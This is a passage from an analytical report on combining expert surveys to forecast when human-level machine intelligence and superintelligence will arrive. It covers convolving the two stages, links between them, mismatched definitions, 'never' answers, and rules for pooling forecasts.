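The same method can test Urban's date, but it requires a complete curve for HLMI. A lognormal curve that starts in 2003 passes through all three of Müller and Bostrom's medians, 2022, 2040 and 2075, and puts less than 1% of the probability before their survey. The three curves fitted earlier can be used for the gap. This approach treats the survey medians as if they were one person's opinions.

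| Curve for the gap | Median gap | Median date, perfect rank order | Median date, independent stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 12 years | 2052 | 2059 |
| Weibull | 14 years | 2054 | 2060 |
| Straight line | 19 years | 2059 | 2061 |

With a lognormal gap and independent stages, the median date is about 2059, one year earlier than Urban's. His date is close because two errors roughly cancel. His guess of 20 years for the gap is about 8 years longer than the lognormal median, and adding medians as if the curves had no skew makes the date about 7 years too early. These errors may not cancel in other forecasts. Alexander's numbers include the median gap, so only the error from adding medians remains, and the date comes out about a decade too early.

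In the right-hand column, which assumes independence, the choice of curve moves the composite date by only two years, compared with seven when the medians were simply added. The median gap depends only on where a curve crosses 50%, but convolution uses the whole curve, and all three curves match the same two survey answers.

The early and late dates also change. With the lognormal gap, adding the two stages' 10% points gives 2024, and adding their 90% points gives 2145. Treating the stages as independent instead gives a range from the early 2030s to the late 2120s, which is still nearly a century wide.

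### Whether a late start means a longer gap

The surveys didn't ask how the gap would change if HLMI came earlier or later, so the link between the two stages has to be assumed. *Convolution Bounds on Quantile Aggregation* (Blanchet, Lam and colleagues, 2020) studies how much a quantile of a sum can vary when the distribution of each part is known but the link between the parts isn't. The exact limits for two quantities come from work published in 1981. For the HLMI curve and the lognormal gap, these limits allow a median date anywhere from 2040 to about 2085.

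Both ends of that range require contrived patterns. To get 2085, gaps would have to be short whenever HLMI came before 2040 and long whenever it came later, with the latest dates paired with the shortest of the long gaps. Simpler patterns give medians much closer together: 2052 if later HLMI dates always go with longer gaps, 2059 if dates and gaps are independent, and about 2060 if later dates always go with shorter gaps. Compared with independence, a positive link therefore changes the median considerably, while a negative link hardly changes it.

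A reversed order, in which early HLMI always goes with a long gap and late HLMI with a short one, does change the rest of the forecast. Superintelligence could not arrive before about 2051. If the gap were independent of when HLMI arrives, superintelligence would have roughly a 10% chance of arriving by the early 2030s.

The main argument for a positive link is that AI research may be easy throughout or hard throughout. If human-level AI needs less computing power or fewer new ideas than expected, the same may be true of the next step. Ajeya Cotra writes in a footnote to Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that anyone who expects slower progress after AI has automated science probably also expects that automation to take longer.

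Alexander's reasons also support this. He thinks self-improving AI could both bring AGI forward and shorten the gaps after it. For his milder milestone, he says some obstacles that might delay AGI, such as a shortage of computing power or basic limits of current methods, might instead appear only after AGI and lengthen the gap. If the same obstacles could slow both stages, his median date for Bostromian superintelligence should fall between 2044 and the mid-2050s.

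*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* quantifies a similar link. Its median estimate is that training AGI with 2020 methods would take 10^36 calculations. If the median were about 10^31, the estimated chance of a takeoff lasting under a year would be about 40%, and under three years about 70%. But "takeoff" here means the time from AI that can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Most of that period comes before human-level AI, so the figures are better evidence for a positive link between stages in general than for one between HLMI and the gap after it.

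The argument for a negative link is based on computing power. If human-level AI arrives late because researchers lacked the right ideas, the world may by then have far more computing power than the first such system needs. Its developers could immediately run many copies or train larger versions, and superintelligence might follow quickly. AI researchers call this unused capacity a "compute overhang".

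*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents this argument as a reconstruction of OpenAI's thinking. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that shorter timelines seem likely to lead to a slower takeoff. The post adds that only a few companies can now build the most advanced systems, so they might agree to slow down after reaching AGI. Such an agreement would be harder later, with more competitors. Its two authors say they don't fully accept the overall case.

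The overhang argument depends on how computing power changes before HLMI arrives. Developers can keep expanding it for some years, so an early HLMI might also leave plenty of room for rapid growth. If limits on chips, electricity or money later slow the expansion, a late HLMI would arrive when more computing power was hard to get. The gap would then be longer, making the link positive again.

Differing definitions of AGI create another negative link between the lengths of the two stages. Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a milder version of it, so they forecast a longer wait from AGI to superintelligence. This affects comparisons between forecasters more than the forecasts of one person who keeps to a single definition.

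For a single forecaster, a positive link seems more likely than a negative one, because it requires only a common cause, and several are plausible. A negative link requires a particular history in which ideas lag well behind hardware. Nobody has measured the strength of either link, but perfect rank order is certainly too strong an assumption, since some causes of delay would affect only one stage. With Müller and Bostrom's numbers and a lognormal gap, this suggests a median date between 2052 and 2059. Models such as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) don't have to assume a strength for the link, because they simulate the stages together from shared inputs.

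## Whether the two questions fit together: events, conditions and "never" answers

A gap measured from HLMI can extend a date for HLMI only if both refer to the same event under the same conditions. The formula for combining two curves shows why, once the gap may depend on when HLMI arrives:

P(superintelligence by year t) = Σ P(HLMI arrives in year x) × P(gap ≤ t − x, if HLMI arrives in year x)

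"HLMI" has to mean the same thing in both factors. Any assumption behind one factor, such as that no war interrupts research, has to apply to the other too. The probabilities for each possible HLMI arrival year have to add up to the chance that HLMI ever arrives, which may be well below 100%.

### Different events under one name

The 2012–13 and 2023 surveys differ in what they mean by superintelligence as well as by HLMI.

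| Survey | HLMI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Does most human professions at least as well as a typical human | Greatly surpasses every human in most professions |
| 2023 | Does every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Vastly better than humans at all professions |

Within each survey, the gap to superintelligence starts at the event forecast in the HLMI question, because the organisers used one definition of HLMI for both questions. Müller and Bostrom's older definition is loose, though. They wrote afterwards that they might have done better to specify "most", which could mean most existing professions or the professions that most working people have. One expert wrote back to them, unable to say what a typical human is.

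A respondent who interprets HLMI the same way in both questions gives a date and a gap that are consistent with each other. The survey medians combine respondents with different interpretations, so the median date may come from someone with a demanding version of HLMI in mind and the median gap from someone with a less demanding one.

Taking the date from one survey and the gap from the other is a bigger mistake. Suppose the four events in the table happen in these years (the dates are invented):

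- 2040: HLMI as defined in 2012–13
- 2055: HLMI as defined in 2023
- 2058: superintelligence as defined in 2012–13
- 2065: superintelligence as defined in 2023

The gap is 18 years by the older definitions and 10 by the newer ones. Adding the newer gap to the older HLMI date gives 2050, five years before the newer survey's HLMI date. This sum leaves out the progress from a typical worker's level in most professions to better than human workers at everything. Adding the older gap to the newer HLMI date counts that progress twice and gives 2073, eight years after the last of the four events.

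Combining the HLMI date from the 2024 survey with the gap from the 2023 survey is safer, because AI Impacts kept the same definition of HLMI. It still assumes that researchers' views of the gap didn't change between the surveys, even though their HLMI date moved by five years in that time.

In the 2012–13 survey, superintelligence can't arrive before HLMI, because a machine that far surpasses everyone in most professions also matches a typical human in them. That order isn't guaranteed when the two definitions come from different surveys, because AI systems are much better at some things than at others. A machine might far outperform every lawyer, accountant and engineer, and most other workers too, yet be unable to fit a bathroom. It would count as superintelligence in the older survey but not as HLMI in the newer one. The gap from HLMI to superintelligence would then be negative, which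 no waiting-time curve allows.

Uneven abilities also make the gap between HLMI and superintelligence hard to picture, even within the 2023 survey. By the survey's definition, HLMI arrives when machines master the last remaining task, and by then they may have been vastly better than people at nearly everything else for years. In that case, the gap is the time their weakest abilities take to go from better than human to vastly better. A respondent who imagines superintelligence as a general leap that begins after HLMI is estimating a different period.

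### Tasks or occupations: 2047 or 2116

AI Impacts has also described the starting event in a second way. In each round, it asked some respondents about HLMI and others about the full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should then come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but respondents put it decades later in every round.

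| Survey | Year by which HLMI reaches 50% | Year by which FAOL reaches 50% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The figures up to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 from Portfolio. The difference between FAOL and HLMI is just as clear in the raw 2023 answers that AI Impacts tabulated, so it doesn't come from curve fitting. Among respondents who answered in years, the median wait for a 50% chance was 70 years for FAOL and 20 for HLMI. Among those who answered in probabilities, the median chance of FAOL within 50 years was only 10%, while the median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 50%.

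Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the difference. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the difference is an effect of wording. Respondents may also see the two as less closely connected than the definitions imply. For example, someone might think that doing a job includes deciding which task comes next and being responsible for the result, which a list of tasks leaves out.

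The wording also differed in that only the HLMI question included the assumption that no major disruption would interrupt science. This probably explains little of the gap between the answers. In the 2023 results, the HLMI curve passes 50% in 2047, while the FAOL curve reaches only 20% by 2051. For the missing assumption to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to expect disruption to prevent or delay FAOL in about 60% of the cases where it would otherwise arrive by then (this report's calculation, as are those below without a named source).

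The questions that came before the FAOL question seem a more promising explanation. Respondents had already dated the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last to go and dated that too. Someone who has just put a year on the hardest job to automate can hardly give an earlier year for all jobs together. Respondents to the HLMI question had no such prompt to think of the hardest task. The organisers of the 2024 round also call the reason for the difference unclear.

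This uncertainty about the starting event affects a composite date more than anything discussed so far. Adding the straight-line gap of about 24 years from the 2023 answers gives 2071 when starting from HLMI (2047) and 2140 when starting from FAOL (2116). Strictly, only 2071 is valid, because respondents judged the gap from HLMI. Starting from 2116 makes sense only if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, but then the survey gives two dates for that event and no way to choose between them.

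The 2071 date also conflicts with the survey it comes from. It is meant to be the year when machines vastly better than humans at all professions become as likely as not, but the FAOL answers don't give even odds to machines merely better than humans at all occupations until 2116, 45 years later. Treating HLMI and the gap as independent moves the composite date to between the late 2070s and about 2090, depending on the curve for the gap. That is still before 2116, so one person could not consistently hold the survey's results for HLMI, the gap and FAOL.

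AI Impacts' reanalysis of the 2023 data treated HLMI and FAOL as two ways of asking one question. It pooled the answers with equal weight, using a different method to combine them, and found a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adding 24 years to 2073 gives 2097. The combined figure is a compromise between two descriptions that respondents evidently didn't regard as equivalent, and it remains unclear which one is closer to their real views.

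The argument for combining the two questions is mainly about how people use the results. The reanalysis checked 20 articles citing the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The sample is small, but people who learn of the survey through such articles will rarely find out that there is a second date.

### What respondents had to assume

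Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption when they estimated the date of HLMI, but not when they estimated the gap between HLMI and superintelligence. A respondent who feared a major war would therefore have left it out of her HLMI date but could have allowed for it in the gap. A date that combines the two answers excludes disruption before HLMI but may allow for it afterwards.

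People who quote the date usually want a forecast for the actual world, where disruption could happen at any time. Allowing for disruption can move the median several years later. The lognormal curve fitted earlier to the survey's HLMI dates has a median of 2040. If there is a 20% chance of a disruption that prevents HLMI for good, the overall probability by 2040 is 80% of 50%, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the original curve reaches 50 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%, in about 2047. A disruption that only delayed HLMI would move the date less.

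Respondents also had to decide what the questionnaire meant by "major negative disruption". A world war would surely count, but some respondents might see an international agreement to pause AI research as a sensible policy rather than a disruption. Two people with identical beliefs about technology and politics could therefore give different dates. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had used a different condition in a 2011 poll, asking participants to assume that "no global catastrophe halts progress". An agreed pause is clearly not a catastrophe, so those participants had to allow for one in their estimates.

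The gap can be judged on the assumption that HLMI will exist, as long as the calculation also includes the chance that HLMI arrives. The formula needs this conditional probability. But the assumption puts sceptics in an odd position. A person who gives HLMI a 30% chance has to imagine a future in which she was wrong about how hard it is. She may reasonably expect superintelligence to follow quickly in that future, because AI will have turned out easier than she thinks it is. If the calculation leaves out the 30%, her short gap will make her seem to expect superintelligence sooner than she does.

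### When "never" removes the median date

Of the 170 respondents to Müller and Bostrom's question about HLMI, 2 (1.2%) answered "never" for the 10% probability, 7 (4.1%) for 50% and 28 (16.5%) for 90%. The published HLMI dates exclude these answers, but the figures for the gap cover all respondents, so the 2040 date and the gap come from slightly different groups of people.

A respondent who ticks "never" for 90% means that her probability that HLMI will ever exist stays below 90%. She sees more than a 10% chance that it will never exist, but she may still expect it to arrive. If she ticks "never" for 50%, she thinks it more likely than not that HLMI will never exist.

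We can include the "never" answers by treating them as later than any year. For the 50% date, the median of all 170 answers is then at about the 52nd percentile of the 163 that named a year, so it would probably stay close to 2040. For the 90% date, the median is at about the 60th percentile of the 142 that named a year. It would therefore be later than the published 2075, but we would need the individual answers to work out how much later.

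Even with "never" put back, the survey doesn't measure how likely respondents thought HLMI was to arrive at all. Someone who named a year for 90% may put the chance that it never arrives anywhere from zero to 10%. The answers also seem to understate respondents' doubts. When choosing promising research approaches earlier in the questionnaire, 17.8% selected "No method will ever contribute to this aim". That is about 30 responses, yet only 7 ticked "never" for the 50% date. More than 20 respondents must have indicated that no method would help to achieve HLMI and then named a year by which it would have a 50% chance of arriving. They may have misread the option, or named a year because they were asked for one.

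"Never" was a far more common answer at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. Participants chose one of five answers to the question of when machines would first be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom obtained the results from the organisers, and they show that 50 of 123 people, or 41%, chose "never". We can't use this figure to correct the later survey, because the audience was different and "every other aspect" is a higher bar than "most human professions". But it does make it unsafe to assume that the chance of "never" is negligible.

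The chance that HLMI never arrives matters more in a chain, because the chance that superintelligence never follows comes on top of it. Suppose a forecaster gives HLMI an 80% chance of ever arriving and superintelligence a 60% chance of ever following it:

0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48

An expert who gives superintelligence a 48% chance of ever existing has no median date for it, because her cumulative probability never reaches 50%. She can still give a median date for HLMI in the cases where it arrives, and a median gap between HLMI and superintelligence in the cases where superintelligence follows. Adding those two numbers produces an ordinary-looking date for her, even though she thinks superintelligence will probably never exist.

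"Never" answers can make the median date much later before they leave no median date at all. The next table is based on the HLMI curve and the lognormal gap fitted to Müller and Bostrom's survey, assuming that the two are independent and apply only when each stage is completed.

| Chance HLMI ever arrives | Chance superintelligence ever follows | Overall chance | Year when the overall chance reaches 50% |
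|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 2059 |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | about 2070 |
| 80% | 70% | 56% | about 2125 |
| 80% | 60% | 48% | never |

Adding the two conditional medians gives 2052 in every row. In the third row, the overall chance reaches 50% only when the curve for the completed cases reaches 50 ÷ 56 = 89%, far out in its tail. The last two rows differ so little that a forecaster could hesitate between them, yet one gives a median date in the 2120s and the other gives none. In such cases, the overall chance and the probability by a few fixed years are much more stable summaries than the median.

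### A conditional median of 2050

A more recent survey reports the overall chance and the conditional date separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May 2026 round of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP is a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions in geopolitical tournaments.

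Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, if it happened. The median expert's probability was 80%. The conditional forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

The post's heading refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which a hurried reader could take to mean even odds by that year. Multiplying by the 80% gives the overall probabilities:

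| Year | Probability if it happens before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. If the probability rises in a straight line between those years, that happens in about 2057 or 2058. The other 20% covers every date after 2100 as well as "never".

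The 40% calls for some caution because it multiplies two survey medians, which may come from different experts. Suppose three panellists put the chance that the panel agrees before 2100 at 80%, 60% and 95%. If it does agree before 2100, they put the chance that it does so by 2050 at 20%, 50% and 60% respectively. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' overall chances of agreement by 2050 are 16%, 30% and 57%, with a median of 30%. Calculating the actual median requires multiplying each expert's two answers first.

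The panel's date also cannot serve as the start of either survey's gap. The post defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour. This standard is well above a typical human's level, but it excludes physical work, and a system could meet it while being far too expensive to count as HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys.

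A footnote in the same post gives another definition, the first year in which a commercial system exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. "Top human performance" is more demanding than the 90th percentile, while "the vast majority" of tasks may leave out whole occupations. The conditional dates fit the 80% probability only if panellists had the same definition in mind for both.

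### Forecasting what a panel will say

The event in the panel's question is a majority of the panel agreeing that AGI exists, which is also not quite the same as AGI arriving. An earlier LEAP question with similar wording caused a dispute in late 2025. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, analyzes what went wrong.

The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and it originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one. But panellists had actually predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The 23% was therefore a predicted share of votes, which doesn't reveal how probable the panellists think rapid progress is. Similarly, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that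 the candidate will win.

Even the probability that the panel's most common choice is "rapid" would differ from the probability of rapid progress, because the panel can be wrong. titotal gives the example of someone who puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%. She expects the panel to choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and with 20% probability if it isn't:

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

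She should answer 36%, although she gives rapid progress only a 23% chance. The best answer to the vote-share question also depends on the scoring rule. In a similar example, titotal calculates that the best answer is 35% of the panel under the rule the institute used and 20% under another common rule. Few people would work this out during a long survey, and at least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question.

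The institute's researchers defended the approach in reply to titotal. They argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the institute can measure and reward accuracy. Asking about the panel also helps to separate a stubborn panellist's own opinion from what she expects her peers to conclude. The researchers added that the problem had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that this was a fair point. But a single question can't separate a belief about AI from a belief about the panel. As titotal suggests, the institute could have asked directly for the probability of rapid progress and used other questions for scoring.

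The Forecasting Research Institute has corrected *Introducing LEAP*, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate, but it can't undo any misunderstanding among the people who answered the question.

The 2026 question about AGI avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities, because panellists gave the probability that a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists. But the panel's agreement is still not the same as AGI existing. At a probability as high as 80%, this difference may change the overall chance only slightly. Someone who gives AGI an 85% chance before 2100, and expects the panel to judge correctly nine times out of ten whether or not AGI exists, should answer 78%. The difference could change the date more. If the panel takes five years to recognise AGI, the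 2050 date is five years too late as a starting point for the gap to superintelligence.

Researchers disagree about whether AGI, the starting event, has happened. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on a Romanian technology site, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news outlet Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. On that definition, 22.3% said AGI already exists, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% said nobody could build it. The gap between AGI and superintelligence has therefore already begun according to the 22.3%, and it has no starting date for the 3.9%.

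The sample is small and the definition much less demanding than those in the AI Impacts surveys, so the answers don't contradict a date of 2042 for HLMI. Cybernews also asked directly when superintelligence would arrive, which avoids having to match two stages. Of those who answered, 5.9% said it already exists, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25 years.

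## Combining many people's forecasts into one

The recalculation of Urban's date treated the survey medians as the beliefs of one imaginary respondent. Real surveys have hundreds of respondents, who disagree about both stages. Getting a single date from them requires a rule for combining their forecasts. It also requires deciding whether to chain the two stages for each person and then combine the results, or to combine the forecasts for each stage and then chain those.

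### Three experts and the median participant

Suppose three experts are each certain about when HLMI will arrive and how long the gap will be (the numbers are invented):

| | HLMI | Gap | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2030 | 5 years | 2035 |
| Expert B | 2040 | 60 years | 2100 |
| Expert C | 2090 | 20 years | 2110 |
| Median | 2040 | 20 years | 2100 |

Adding the median HLMI date (2040) to the median gap (20 years) gives 2060 for superintelligence, but nobody in the group expects it anywhere near then. The median of the experts' own dates for superintelligence is 2100. The "median participant" behind the 2060 figure combines B's HLMI date with C's gap.

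The error arises because the two medians don't show which expert gave which answer. Skewed curves can't explain it, because these experts have no uncertainty. The same three dates and three gaps can be paired in six ways, and the median total is then 2050, 2060, 2090 (twice), 2095 or 2100 (this report's own arithmetic, as are the other results below without a named source). The two published medians would be the same in all six cases. Their sum is right in only one, where the expert with the earliest date also has the shortest gap and the expert with the latest date has the longest.

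Convolving the dates and gaps after pooling them doesn't correct the error. If each of the three dates and each of the three gaps gets a probability of one third, and dates and gaps are treated as independent, there are nine possible totals, with a median of 2090. The chance of superintelligence by 2060 is then four in nine, although only one expert in three expects it by that year.

Six of those nine totals combine one expert's date with another expert's gap. C's 20-year gap is her estimate for an HLMI built in 2090, with the computers and theories of that time. Nobody asked her about an HLMI built in 2030, and her estimate for that may be quite different.

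It is therefore better to chain each person's stages first and then pool across people. For experts who are unsure about their answers, chaining means convolving each person's two curves, allowing for any link that person sees between the stages. One exception is a study that deliberately asks different people about each stage, for example machine-learning researchers about HLMI and chip engineers or economists about the gap. No respondent then forecasts the total, so the organisers have to pool each stage separately and assume a link between the stages.

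### Whether the 2012–13 answers can be chained person by person

Respondents answered all the questions on a single web page, so each completed form contains one person's dates for HLMI and the same person's probabilities for the gap. In principle, these can be combined into a total for each respondent. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they had put the raw data on the website of their conference series, Philosophy and Theory of AI, but the results page there now has only a reference to the published chapter. Without the individual forms, nobody can calculate the median of the respondents' own totals.

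In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, J. Mark Bishop argues that working across most professions at once takes a kind of holistic understanding that he can't envisage a machine achieving. He says this forces him to answer "never" to the question of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, and "zero" to the question of how likely superintelligence is within 2 or 30 years after that. He therefore has no date for superintelligence. If he entered those answers on the form, the published figures include his "zero" but leave out his "never", because the HLMI averages exclude "never" answers.

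Müller and Bostrom also published medians for each of the four groups, which roughly show how the answers pair up. The last two columns below use a lognormal curve for the gap and simple addition.

| Group | Responses | Median date for HLMI | Median chance within 2 / 30 years | Median gap | Composite date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 72 | 2040 | 15% / 90% | 7 years | 2047 |
| PT-AI conference | 43 | 2048 | 10% / 60% | 19 years | 2067 |
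| Greek association | 26 | 2050 | 5% / 55% | 25 years | 2075 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 | 2050 | 5% / 50% | 30 years | 2080 |
| Everyone | 170 | 2040 | 10% / 75% | 12 years | 2052 |

The group with the earliest HLMI date also has by far the shortest gap. If individuals follow the same pattern, the middle date and the middle gap come from similar people, and adding the medians causes less error than in the three-expert example. But four groups are weak evidence about 170 responses, and each group's composite date is still a sum of medians that may come from different members.

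The table also shows how much the overall date depends on who was invited. The AGI conferences supplied 42% of the responses, and Müller and Bostrom describe the conference participants as committed to the view that the field should return to general AI. Each of the other three groups, which together supplied 98 of the 170 responses, has a composite date at least 15 years later than the overall date.

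The 2023 survey might allow a separate calculation for each person. Grace and colleagues had usable HLMI dates from 1,714 of 2,778 respondents, and 282 respondents answered questions about the gap between HLMI and superintelligence. If the questions were assigned independently at random, about 170 people answered both sets. That would be enough for a useful median, although each person's answer about the gap would still consist of only two probabilities.

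### Four rules for pooling

A pooling rule combines the experts' curves for superintelligence into one. In the formulas below, Fᵢ(t) is the probability that expert i gives to superintelligence arriving by year t, Qᵢ(p) is the year in which that expert's curve reaches probability p, and n is the number of experts.

- Mean of probabilities: F(t) = [F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n
- Mean of years: Q(p) = [Q₁(p) + … + Qₙ(p)] ÷ n
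- Median curve: F(t) = the middle value of F₁(t), …, Fₙ(t)
- Geometric mean of odds: O(t) = [O₁(t) × … × Oₙ(t)]^(1/n), where O(t) = F(t) ÷ [1 − F(t)]

On a chart of the experts' forecasts, with years along the bottom and probability up the side, the mean of probabilities averages the curves vertically, and the mean of years averages them horizontally. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 75% corresponds to odds of 3. The geometric mean of odds multiplies the odds from all n experts, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability.

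With an odd number of experts, the median curve is the same whether we take the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. For example, the middle probability for 2050 is at least 30% exactly when more than half of the experts give at least a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2050. This is also exactly when the middle year for reaching 30% is 2050 or earlier. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that the two methods agree under certain conditions. With an even number of experts, they can differ because the median is usually defined as the midpoint between the two middle values.

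### A test on two experts

Suppose one expert spreads her probability evenly over the years from 2027 to 2037, and another spreads his evenly from 2070 to 2110. Her median date is 2032 and his is 2090. The rules give these probabilities that superintelligence will have arrived:

| Rule | By 2032 | By 2050 | By 2061 | By 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 25% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
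| Mean of years | 0% | 6% | 50% | 100% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0% | undefined | undefined | 100% |

Averaging years puts the median date at 2061, halfway between 2032 and 2090, but both experts consider an arrival in that year impossible. The pooled curve runs from mid-2048 to mid-2073, and 86% of its probability falls in years that both experts rule out.

Averaging probabilities gives a curve that climbs to 50% by 2037, stays flat until 2070 and then climbs again. Every year from 2037 to 2070 is a median, so there is no single median date. The curve accurately reflects the experts' disagreement about whether superintelligence will arrive early or late, and our uncertainty about which expert to believe.

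The odds rule fails because both experts reach complete certainty. Before 2037, his odds are zero and hers are finite, so the product is zero. From 2037 to 2070, her odds are infinite and his are still zero, and zero times infinity is undefined. Once his odds rise above zero, her infinite odds make the result 100%. Whenever the rule gives an answer, one expert's certainty overrides the other's opinion.

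With only two experts, the median is the midpoint, so taking the median of their probabilities for each year gives the mean of probabilities, and taking the median of their years for each probability gives the mean of years. Adding a third expert makes the two methods agree, but the median then ignores whichever expert is in the minority. If the third expert agrees with the early expert, the median curve is identical to the early expert's curve, with a median date of 2032 and a 100% chance by 2050. If she agrees with the late expert, the median date is 2090 and the chance by 2050 is zero. Her forecast alone can therefore move the median date by 58 years. Averaging probabilities would give a chance by 2050 of 67% in the first case and 33% in the second.

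### When each rule makes sense

The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a clear justification for averaging probabilities. Suppose one expert has taken all the available information into account, the others add nothing useful, and we can't tell which expert is which. Each is then equally likely to be the fully informed one, so the overall probability is the average of their probabilities.

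The post also shows that the odds rule can give inconsistent answers. Its example, with dates added here, has three experts who divide their probability between arrival by 2040, arrival in the 2040s and arrival later or never:

| | By 2040 | In the 2040s | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The odds rule gives each of the three outcomes 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, but the total should be 100% because one of them must happen. The rule also gives two different answers for arrival in the 2040s. Applying it directly to that decade gives 32.5%, but applying it to arrival by 2050 and subtracting its result for arrival by 2040 gives 35%. Averaging probabilities gives each outcome one third, and both ways of calculating the 2040s figure agree.

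Supporters of the geometric mean of odds object that the mean of probabilities hardly responds to very low forecasts. Tom Adamczewski, who wrote the 2024 reanalysis of the 2023 survey for AI Impacts, illustrates this with two experts who give 10% and 1%. If the second expert changes her answer to 0.1%, the mean of probabilities falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. If she had good reasons for lowering her forecast tenfold, the geometric mean reflects them better.

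The odds rule also gives the same result whether experts update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are pooled. Suppose two experts give an event 10% and 50%, then learn something that both agree should triple the odds. They move to 25% and 75%, and pooling these updated forecasts gives 50%. Pooling their original forecasts gives 25%, and tripling the pooled odds also gives 50%. With the mean of probabilities, the order changes the result. Averaging first gives 30%, which the news raises to 56%, but averaging the updated forecasts gives 50%.

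A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a simulation in which experts all follow the same stream of evidence but stop at different, unknown times. Averaging log odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, did better than averaging probabilities. The experts who had seen the most evidence tended to give the most extreme forecasts, and averaging log odds gives those forecasts more influence. The commenter adds that medians and log odds also beat average probabilities on single yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, but thinks averaging probabilities is probably better for adding up several forecasts into a composite result.

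Neither rule works when experts have separate evidence. As the post points out, if everyone starts at 50% and two experts each find independent evidence that lowers their own forecast to 25%, the combined evidence supports 10%, but both rules return 25%. The correct answer is outside the range of the individual forecasts, and finding it requires knowing what each expert knew beforehand.

Averaging years has a better record than the two-expert test suggests. According to *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013), it always produces a curve with the same mean as averaging probabilities but a smaller spread. In the two-expert example, both pooled curves have a mean of 2061, but the standard deviation is about 7 years when averaging years and about 30 when averaging probabilities. The paper compared the two methods on economic growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey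 of Professional Forecasters. Averaging quantiles, the general form of averaging years, did better whether the average probability forecast was overconfident or underconfident.

Taking the middle of several forecasts makes sense for inflation because professional forecasters largely agree about how the economy works. If one expects 2% and another 3%, 2.5% is a reasonable compromise that both consider possible. When one expert expects superintelligence in the 2030s and another in the 2090s, they usually disagree about something more basic, such as whether current methods can produce it at all, and both may consider the 2060s unlikely.

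A narrow pooled curve is also dangerous if experts are already too sure of themselves. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* tested quantile averaging on data from 49 studies of expert judgement. It gave the most informative forecasts of the methods compared, but they were less statistically accurate. In 28 of the 49 studies, a standard test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were accurate. When the experts were weighted by their performance, that number fell to 3. Nobody can yet measure how well experts predict the date of superintelligence, so the weights would have to be based on how well they forecast other things.

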